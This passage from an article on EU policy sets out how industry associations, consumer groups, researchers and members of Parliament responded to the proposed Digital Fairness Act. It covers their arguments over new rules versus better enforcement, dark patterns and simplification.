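Other objections are to having a new act at all, so almost no amendment would resolve them. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital fairness* (2025) opposed a new act a year before the text existed. It argued that EU consumer law rests on broad principles that can be applied to new practices, that a new act would merely duplicate this law, and that the push for one came from a mistaken belief that technology companies need special regulation. The last point doesn't fit the published proposal well, since most of the proposal applies to every trader. The joint industry letter of March 2026, which DIGITALEUROPE published, added that the plan contradicted the Commission's commitments to simplification and competitiveness.

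Bernhard Rohleder, the head of Bitkom, told ZDFheute that the act would add bureaucracy without decisively improving consumer protection. Yet Bitkom (2026) also asks for clear EU rules, which is a problem for the industry's case because specific rules make the law longer but often easier to follow. A developer can understand "show the price in euros" without a lawyer, but would probably need one to interpret "professional diligence". The DFA would add a lot of text, but the rules that companies find hardest to apply are mostly short and general.

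SMEunited says that rivals, especially from outside the EU, undercut honest small firms by ignoring the rules. It concludes that the EU needs enforcement, not more law. The same facts could support a blacklist, because an authority can act faster against a firm that breaks the rules when it has less to prove.

Retailers are less opposed to new law than DIGITALEUROPE is. They accept rules for "genuine regulatory gaps", although their own associations found in a 2024 study that existing law was largely fit for purpose on dark patterns. In *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) likewise calls protection against unfair online practices essential but wants clear and proportionate rules.

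Alexandre de Streel of the think tank CERRE takes a position between the two camps. He told ZDFheute that the act must fit with existing laws and simplify them, because "just another law" would not help European competitiveness. He would first strengthen the national authorities.

### Who supports the act?

BEUC supports the proposal and expects it to provide "clearer guardrails". In March, its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) had put updating the core concepts of consumer law first among its requests, but the Commission left most of those concepts unchanged. Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi credits the Commission's team with years of serious work but thinks the act leaves too much for users to do, which is also a complaint about simplicity, from the consumer's side.

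The researchers whose statements the Science Media Center Germany collected on 13 November were also broadly positive. Busch and colleagues see the act as an important adaptation to changing digital markets. They think it could combine consumer protection, competition and legal certainty if authorities enforce it consistently. The business groups make a similar demand for enforcement, but the two sides disagree about whether better enforcement should accompany the new rules or replace them.

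The members of Parliament who have spoken mostly want more rules. Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat, and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens criticised the off switch as too weak. Spain's government asked for clear safeguards for minors, while Germany's has received conflicting advice from its own experts. According to the Digital Fairness Act Newsletter, the Commission told members at the January hearing that 70% of respondents to its consultation supported binding EU rules in areas such as dark patterns and addictive design. Politicians who want a stricter act will probably quote that figure, despite the consultation's limits.

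CCIA Europe fears a "legislative bidding war" in which Parliament and the Council keep adding to the text. The fear is reasonable, because members of Parliament have already asked for stricter defaults and the Stop Killing Games campaign wants a chapter on server shutdowns. Few people will campaign for a uniform rule on calculating discounts for goods such as strawberries, though retailers would notice that kind of simplification.
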